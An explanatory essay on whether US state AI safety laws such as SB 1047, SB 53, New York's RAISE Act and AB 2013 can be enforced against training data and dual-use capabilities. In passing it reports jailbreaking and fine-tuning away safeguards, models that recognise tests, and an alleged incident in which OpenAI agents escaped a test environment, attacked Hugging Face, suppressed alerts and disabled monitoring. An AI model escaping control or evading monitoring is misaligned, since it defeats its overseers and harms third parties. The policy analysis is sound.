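# Can AI safety laws be enforced against training data and dual-use capability?

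## What a safety statute needs in order to be enforced

An AI safety statute aims to keep powerful AI models from contributing to serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid or the making of a biological weapon. These statutes are recent and make up only part of AI legislation. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decision software and rogue AI systems. The safety statutes cover general-purpose models, which can write text, produce code and do many other tasks. Critics argue that nobody can enforce these statutes, or at least not without hurting the people who defend against attacks. The critics point to the data models learn from and to abilities that can be used for both good and harm.

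A hospital uses an AI model to look for flaws in the program that stores its patient records, learns that a certain malformed request would open the database to anyone, and installs a fix. An intruder who runs the same model on the same program before the fix gets the same output and copies the records. The ability to find such flaws is a dual-use capability because it serves both protective and harmful ends. Models already have this ability to a considerable degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts wrote using evidence from before December 2025, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI by then, and the experts could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

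### Where a model's abilities come from

A developer begins with training data, which is the text, code, images or biological sequences that a model learns from. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a language model as filling in blanks. The training program hides a word, the model guesses it, and the program adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections so that the next guess comes closer. After a vast number of repetitions, those strengths, called the model weights, are what the developer has paid to produce. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The model's ability to find software flaws comes from patterns spread across the data, not from an instruction someone wrote, so an inspector can't point to a line of code that produces it.

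The repetitions require computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP) and which runs on specialised chips in large data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can pay that. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each statute sets its own definition. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

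Changing a finished model is far cheaper than training a new one. Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of new data, and Wang and colleagues point out that a person can do it without knowing how the original developer built the model. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so that it gains some of the other's ability without anyone handing over data or weights. A model may also do better on a hard problem if its operator gives it more computation while it works on an answer.

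Before release, developers usually add refusal training, filters and monitoring to stop harmful use. These safeguards limit what users can get out of a model but leave most of its underlying ability in place. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) explicitly separates access from ability by training a model to answer hazardous questions when a special marker is present and refuse when it is absent. Only the operator's software can put the marker where it works, and the model keeps the hazardous knowledge even when it refuses. Users can still sometimes jailbreak a model, meaning get help its safeguards are meant to refuse, by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

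Different parties hold these ingredients. Much of the raw data is on the public web, but only the developer knows which documents it picked and which it rejected. A cloud company can see how much computation a developer rents from it because it meters usage for billing. A chip maker can't see how much computation is done on the chips it has sold. Researchers have proposed chips that would make large training runs visible to regulators, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that the technical feasibility still needs study. The weights stay on the developer's servers unless it publishes them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune the safeguards away without being monitored.

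### Four things a statute can regulate

A legislature can regulate the training data, the model's capability, the developer's procedures or the user's conduct.

A rule about data might forbid certain material in training, order its removal, or impose only a disclosure duty, which requires a company to publish or report facts but not to change the product. Regulating data can address a problem early, before it spreads to every application built on the model. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that a developer can avoid such a rule by buying the material from offshore brokers or collecting it outside the state's reach.

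Rules about capability apply to the finished model. They might require tests before release, or bar the release of a model that can do some specified thing. They also include export controls, which require a government licence before specified goods, software or technology reach foreign persons or places, and so limit who may receive a capability that remains lawful at home. The legislature must first define which models it means, usually by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A common proposal is 10²⁶ FLOP. Wang and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model has no single purpose for a rule to target, so regulators fall back on size and computation, which all such models have and which are easy to measure but are poor measures of any particular danger.

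Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company. The law might apply once a developer's yearly spending on research or computation passes a threshold, and it would cover the developer's activities as a whole, including some unrelated to any model's properties, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders. American law has long regulated banks and insurers this way because their products change too fast for product rules. Such a law typically imposes a process duty, which requires the company to adopt, follow and document safety procedures but sets no fixed limit on what the model can do. The central document is usually a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. The weakness of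 this approach is that a company can write an undemanding policy and comply by following it.

The remaining target for regulation is the user. Breaking into a hospital's database is a crime whatever tool the intruder used, and a law against it doesn't restrict the hospital. Wang and colleagues favour this approach and recommend rules on uses and their effects. But punishment comes only after the records have been taken, and an intruder who works through anonymous accounts and foreign servers may never be prosecuted.

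### The two arguments

The argument about data runs as follows.

1. To forbid hazardous training data, a statute has to define it, and hazardous data is hard to define, because the same text often serves research and attack.
2. Outsiders cannot see what a developer trained its model on, so they cannot tell whether it obeyed.
3. Removing the data may not remove the ability.
4. A rule on training data is therefore unenforceable, and obedience to it would not make the model safe.

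A detailed account of a virus can help a weapons maker or speed up a vaccine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biological material out of training data. They concede that any real boundary between acceptable and unacceptable leaves grey areas that people can exploit, and they avoided this difficulty by adopting an existing set of test questions as their target. They also found that no developer that had publicly mentioned doing its own filtering had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it judged the result. The filtered models in the study could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool.

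Still, these premises do not fully support the conclusion. Hazardous data is hard to define, but a legislature can name particular categories of material without a general definition. Outsiders cannot see the data because developers have commercial reasons to hide it and few laws require disclosure. A statute could grant powers of inspection, though this would compromise some trade secrets. How much it matters that some ability survives filtering depends on what the rule is expected to achieve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, whereas an adversary would find it quite expensive. A filter that takes money and skill to defeat still provides some protection, though less than a legislator may have promised.

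The second argument concerns dual use. Some opponents used a version of it against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed.

1. Defence and attack draw on the same ability, and they differ in who uses it and to what end.
2. A test of the model measures the ability and cannot reveal the purpose of a future user.
3. A limit on the model therefore falls on all users alike.
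4. A strict limit takes the tool away from defenders, and a loose one leaves it with attackers.
5. So no limit on the model stops attackers without disarming defenders.

The claim about testing is the best supported. Curl and Rozenshtein compare a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine it is put in. Even a model's ability is hard to test. Wang and colleagues note that evaluators of a general-purpose model have no defined task to score it against, so they use benchmarks that often look little like real work. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. The dilemma may also be worse than the premises imply. If an attacker can get a comparable model from somewhere the statute does not reach, a strict limit deprives the hospital of its tool while barely hindering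 the attacker.

The argument is most open to challenge in its step from testing to a uniform limit. A developer can offer tiered access, giving vetted users the same model as everyone else but with fewer safeguards. It might even maintain two versions. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a technique by which one training run produces a model with a dual-use ability and another without it, although the experiments used harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, such as knowledge of Spanish. Either arrangement lets the developer draw the distinction that a test of the model cannot, but only as long as the developer can tell a hospital from someone posing as one and the weights stay on its own servers. The argument also applies only to limits on capability, not to a process duty or a law on hacking.

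### Four questions for any such law

Whether a statute escapes these objections depends on whether legislators can define the rule, whether anyone can detect a breach, whether a penalty can deter violations, and whether compliance reduces the harm.

A company must be able to tell from a statute's definitions, before it acts, whether the law covers it and what the law requires. A compute threshold can leave this unclear even though it is a number. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, and whether a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point counts twice. Each question has several reasonable answers, and a company near the threshold will prefer whichever keeps it below. Even a clear threshold may cover the wrong models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models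 at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

How easily a regulator can detect a violation depends heavily on the duty. It can easily check whether a company submitted a model for review. Checking whether the company's engineers follow its published safety framework takes audits, investigations or a whistleblower. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that these methods cost more and detect fewer violations.

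To enforce a penalty, an agency needs legal authority, expertise, a budget and an offender within its reach. The expected fine must also exceed the gain from the breach. Suppose a company saves $500,000 by skipping tests, the fine is $1 million, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The expected fine is $100,000, so the breach pays. To change that, the legislature must raise the fine above $5 million or the regulator must raise the chance of discovery above one half. By this calculation, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of discovery. However, Curl and Rozenshtein cite a review of research on crime which found that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity. They infer that money for monitoring may achieve more than higher statutory fines. A company with a legal department may still weigh expected costs more carefully than a burglar does.

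A rule can meet all of these requirements and still be useless if it doesn't address the cause of the harm. Suppose several vehicles have hit children outside a school, and the town sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. The sign is clear, a camera records every car that breaks the limit, and the registered owner gets a fine by post. Within a month nobody drives faster than 30, but the injuries continue because delivery vans reversing out of a yard at walking pace were causing them. Similarly, every frontier developer might faithfully publish a summary of its training data while the intruder kept using the flaw-finding model as before.

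A rule that nobody can enforce can still make the public safer, because a developer may filter its data simply because the law requires it, even if no inspector could detect a violation. But it would be rash to count on this. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule without meaningful enforcement may be worse than none, because it gives an illusion of oversight and burdens the companies that comply while bad actors ignore it.

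For a dual-use ability, the reduction in harm has to be a net figure. It is the harm from intrusions that a rule prevents, minus the harm from intrusions that succeed because the rule left a hospital unable to find the flaw first.

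## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which would have regulated both developers' procedures and their models' capabilities. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, and forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even if they had followed the plan. Both houses passed the bill that August, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted laws that require a safety plan without banning the release of such models, and Illinois has passed its own frontier AI law.

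### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. It applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Early versions referred to models with "hazardous capabilities". The final version referred instead to critical harms, which included mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model commits on its own. Such an attack or crime counted if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The final version also covered other harms of similar severity.

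SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training began and to have the means to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and send the state a statement of compliance. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. For a violation that caused harm, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, the caps would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

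The original developer's duties extended to copies of a covered model that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Suppose a gang downloaded such a model, spent $50,000 training away its refusals, and used it to shut down a power grid. The original developer would have had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent this.

### The critics' case

The dual-use objection appears most fully in the Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024), published a week after the Senate passed an early version of the bill. Its main example is MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. The think tank argued that it would have been absurd to prosecute Microsoft for the attack, or to make it certify beforehand that no buyer would ever commit a crime with a PC, and that the same reasoning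 applies to general-purpose models. If a hacker fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is to blame, not Meta. The think tank added that the same computer vision that describes a street to a blind person could help a drone find its target, so even a basic ability could count as hazardous in the wrong hands.

The comparison with a PC fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. In 2000, Microsoft could not watch what its customers did, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can refuse it or close the account. It seems fair to expect more care from a company with that much control. But MafiaBoy's case also shows a weakness in the bill's definition of harm. Estimates of the damage he did range from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, depending on whether they include lost business. The bill's $500 million threshold falls within that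 range, so the state and the developer could each have cited an estimate that supported their case.

The think tank also complained that the shutdown duty would end open-weight releases. The May version of the bill required a developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model, and no developer can do that once other people have the weights.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) attributed the problem to a confusion between release and deployment. Releasing a model means providing its weights and code, while deploying it means running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT. Howard, who works at the research company Answer.AI, wanted the law to cover deployment but not release, because weights are a list of numbers and harm nobody until someone builds a system around them. He also counted a company's internal use of its own model as deployment.

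Howard's best evidence was Dolphin, an altered copy of the Chinese model Qwen 2. Qwen 2's developer had trained it to give the official line on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other programmers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the resulting model, Dolphin, gave quite different answers on both. Wiener had recently proposed ending a developer's responsibility for a copy once someone had fine-tuned it with 25% of the original computation. The Dolphin programmers would have needed roughly 800 times as much training to reach that threshold. The final bill replaced the percentage with the $10 million figure, which has the same defect, because someone can transform a model's behaviour for a tiny fraction of that.

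Howard also argued that the bill's definition of an AI model might not cover a base model, which only predicts missing words. He later learned from legislative staff that the definition was originally meant to cover whole systems, as he recommended. His remedy, a law on deployment, can be enforced against a hospital or a bank, but an intruder who runs downloaded weights on a rented computer is also a deployer and will not file a safety plan.

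Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally that safety is not a property of a model. They give the example of a phishing email, whose text may be an ordinary request to log in and update an account. The fraud lies in the link and the sender, which are available to the recipient's mail filter but not to the model that wrote the text. They would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model. This is convincing for phishing and much of cybersecurity, but less so for detailed help with a pathogen, where a few requests reveal a good deal about the user's purpose and a refusal inconveniences relatively few people.

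Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used their argument against New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then a bill. He argued that the real obstacle to making weapons is getting the materials, and that developers were already adopting external filters and monitoring faster than any legislature could follow. He also found the bill's duties redundant, asking why a developer must meet a separate standard of reasonableness before deployment if an independent audit is thorough.

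His cost figures support his case less well. He asked several language models to estimate the hours needed to comply in the first year, and their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810. The method is weak, as that spread suggests. But even the highest estimate, at an assumed $200 an hour, comes to $562,000, or about half a percent of the $100 million that a covered developer would have spent on training.

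### The sponsors' replies and the veto

Wiener called SB 1047 a light-touch bill. Its supporters answered the worry about start-ups by citing the $100 million threshold, which almost no start-up could reach and which the state could raise. On liability, they said that reasonable care did not require developers to guarantee that nobody would ever misuse the model, and that existing law already required such care.

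Wiener also made concessions in his August 2024 amendments. They removed the penalty of perjury for false statements and a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, both of which the Foundation for American Innovation had attacked. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. These changes addressed much of the objection about open weights but not the dual-use objection, since a developer still had to judge before release what other people might do with the model.

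Newsom instead justified his veto by saying that the bill singled out models for their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He accepted that California needed safety rules and appointed a group of experts to advise on them.

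### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois

Wiener drew on the group's report for a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) calls it the first state statute specifically about frontier development. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have further duties.

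A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and responds to the results. The statute defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. With each new model the developer must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, though the law does not forbid it to release a dangerous model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

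The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments, which became law in 2026, removed that ban and aligned most of the text with SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York still requires faster incident reports than California, and it has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

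| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53 |
| Limit on the model | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incident reports | To the state, within 72 hours | To the state, within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours |
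| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for safety staff | None of its own; general labour law applies |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Not required |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

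These process duties do not limit the model itself, so they neither take tools away from defenders nor directly stop attackers. They can help only if developers take more care because they must describe their precautions publicly.

### Thresholds that miss their target

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it defined dangerous models by their size, and then signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶-operation threshold. The choice of threshold matters less in SB 53, because the developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork but can still release the model. However, SB 53 still does not cover dangerous models below the threshold. As computation gets cheaper, the fixed threshold will also cover more models that are no longer at the frontier. Mondaq cites a projection of around 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

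Revenue is an even more indirect measure. It spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a well-funded laboratory that has yet to sell anything could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Legislators still use plain numbers because companies can tell whether the law applies to them. The first draft of SB 1047 also covered any model of "similar general capability" to one above the threshold. That test came closer to Wiener's concern, but the Foundation for American Innovation objected that no company could know in advance whether it was covered.

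### Who would notice a breach

A process law relies heavily on whistleblower protection because a breach of a safety framework is hard to see from outside the company. Even the Foundation for American Innovation thought SB 1047's whistleblower protections were good and badly needed.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a training team who sees that colleagues skipped a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

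Outside audits wouldn't depend on anybody's courage, but SB 53's requirement for them was removed before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Two other California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do the auditing. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as its author Jerry McNerney first wrote it, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

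SB 813 resembles a scheme put forward in 2025 by Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending. Under Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses private standard-setters, and developers choose whether to join one. Each standard-setter audits its members every year. In return, members cannot be sued when a customer misuses their models, unless they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. If a standard-setter ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its members immediately lose their protection.

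The state could instead license developers directly. A licensing agency would need engineers, but developers could easily outbid it for them, and it would have to keep a single standard up to date for a technology that changes every few months. It would also have the power to stop any release, including for political reasons. Competing private bodies might pay better and revise their standards sooner. But a developer that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one, as banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. Ball relies on the threat of revoking a private body's licence to prevent this. The threat may not be very credible, because revocation would also punish every careful company the body had certified.

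### Holding a company to its own framework

Under SB 53, a large developer violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the developer publishes it. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

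A company can still weaken its framework. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but leaves the substance to the developer. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need official approval. Some frameworks allow for such changes in advance. OpenAI's April 2025 revision says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since vague commitments probably can't lead to the $1 million penalty that precise ones can. The deterrents are embarrassment and the risk that a weak framework will count against the company in a later lawsuit.

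The first public test came within weeks, in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having high cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model had that ability. OpenAI was therefore interpreting a rule that it had written and had allegedly broken. A court could reject its interpretation, but only the attorney general's office can bring the question to court.

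The group complained again in September, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

### California's suit against OpenAI

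The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter and mainly under older law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards during testing, missing signs of earlier escapes and breaking its own policies. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

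*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face and that Wiener called this a mistake. This may be because the statute counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. Howard had warned in 2024 that a model still in training could do harm once its evaluation connected it to outside systems, and he wanted the law to treat that as deployment. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

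A broader definition would not have been enough on its own. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a reporting duty depends on the company's monitoring. According to the complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

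IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement would make it far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and a judge to order it to change them. Such an order could require specific safeguards, which SB 53 does not.

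Getting evidence has been difficult even with legal powers. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a law firm's client note, reports that Bonta's office planned in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Yet according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says that it has briefed the office several times and that every major laboratory has met the same problem. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who thinks the suit might produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A settlement could end the case before much of that evidence became public.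 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state law by statute, which lawyers call preemption. The first serious attempt came in mid-2025, when Senator Ted Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years by threatening their federal funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. Butler (2025) argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order alone cannot block state regulation. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center and firmly opposes preemption, but the order's results so far support him. The task force existed by January 2026, but the Commerce Department's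 list of burdensome state laws had stalled by May, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The White House then asked Congress to act. In its March 2026 framework, it said that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for what third parties do with their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The second point is close to the Foundation for American Innovation's argument about MafiaBoy.

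In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that offered stronger federal rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI. Under the terms described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

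Supporters of a national standard reasonably complain about cost, particularly for small companies that face conflicting definitions in different states. The complaint is weaker for frontier developers, because New York largely copied California. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected at a panel that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California's experience with SB 53 partly supports his objection, since a serious gap appeared within eight months of the law taking effect.

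Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 already covers risk transparency and incident reporting, though it requires no outside audits. The bill would exempt laws that apply to businesses generally, so California could probably still bring suits like the one against OpenAI.

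Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. As of early December, Congress had enacted no preemption, and the state laws stood. If Trahan's version passes, someone will have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state requires faster incident reports and the federal statute requires more audits.

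## California's training data disclosure law and xAI's challenge

SB 53 regulates developers' procedures. California covers training data in an older statute, AB 2013, which Newsom signed on 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047. AB 2013 only requires disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a description of the data they trained on. The legislature mainly wanted to help customers compare products, not to prevent catastrophes, but the law bears directly on the objection that outsiders cannot see what a model learned from. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is suing to block the law.

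### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one, for instance by fine-tuning it in a way that materially changes what it does. It covers free products and systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. A two-person start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model and puts it online must therefore post documentation of its training data before every release or substantial update, just as OpenAI must.

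The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics:

- **Origin:** the datasets' sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Content:** the number of data points, for which a range will do, the types of data, and how the data serves the system's purpose.
- **Legal status:** whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate information about groups of consumers.
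- **Handling:** whether the developer cleaned or altered the data, and why, and whether it used artificially generated data.
- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data and when it first used it.

The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. A general-purpose model that a hospital uses to find flaws in its software would not qualify for the security exemption, because the model also has other uses.

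AB 2013 contains no penalty. Popular AI reports that an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under the same law. At that rate, a missing summary that counted as one violation would cost a frontier developer almost nothing. Anyone can detect a missing summary by checking the developer's website, but judging whether a summary is adequate is harder because the statute does not define "high-level", as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. The attorney general appears to have brought no case under AB 2013 by the end of November 2026.

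### What the companies published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a single page of fewer than 300 words. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the total as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video (a token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word). OpenAI began collecting the data in about 2018, first used it in 2021 and is still collecting. The page names no dataset, website or partner.

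Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the topics one by one. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, compares the two documents and finds that Anthropic's gives more context. Anthropic's document mentions a general-purpose web crawler and explains how the company tries to keep personal information out of the model's answers, but it doesn't identify specific datasets either.

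In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston is much harsher. An AI detector classed the whole disclosure as machine-written, and the file's title still contained the word "draft". More importantly, the disclosure has factual gaps. Anthropic gave the size of its training data as "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. If Claude's training data is similar in size, "billions" is too low by a factor of thousands. For the collection period, Anthropic referred readers to the technical report that accompanies each model, but Johnston could not find the period in the report for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest model. Neither document gave the dates when the data was first used. Anthropic's list of sources also does not clearly cover scanned books, although in 2024 the company had hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world"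 for scanning.

xAI published a summary as well, even though it was suing. According to Popular AI, it names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, and Johnston considers it about as vague as the others. The European Union requires a summary of its own, and for that one xAI ticked a box: xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

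Mondaq describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as compliant with AB 2013, while Johnston thinks Anthropic's falls below the statutory minimum. Johnston seems to be right about the dates, because the statute expressly requires them. But Anthropic has a reasonable defence on the sources, since "the public internet and data we buy" is a high-level summary.

### Looking for pathogen research

None of the twelve topics directly covers whether a developer trained its chatbot on research into how viruses spread between mammals, which a health official might want to know.

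OpenAI's "publicly available data" could include thousands of virology papers or none. The official might learn more from the disclosure about data cleaning, because a developer has to give the purpose of any cleaning it does, and one that removed pathogen research for safety reasons ought to mention it. OpenAI writes only that it processes data to improve its models' "performance and accuracy". That could mean it removes nothing hazardous, but it could equally be that the page omits the detail for brevity, since it refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more.

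Anthropic lists "safety and adversarial data" as one of its data types but doesn't say whether any of it concerns biology. Johnston names virology and biothreat research among the topics readers would want to know about but can't find there.

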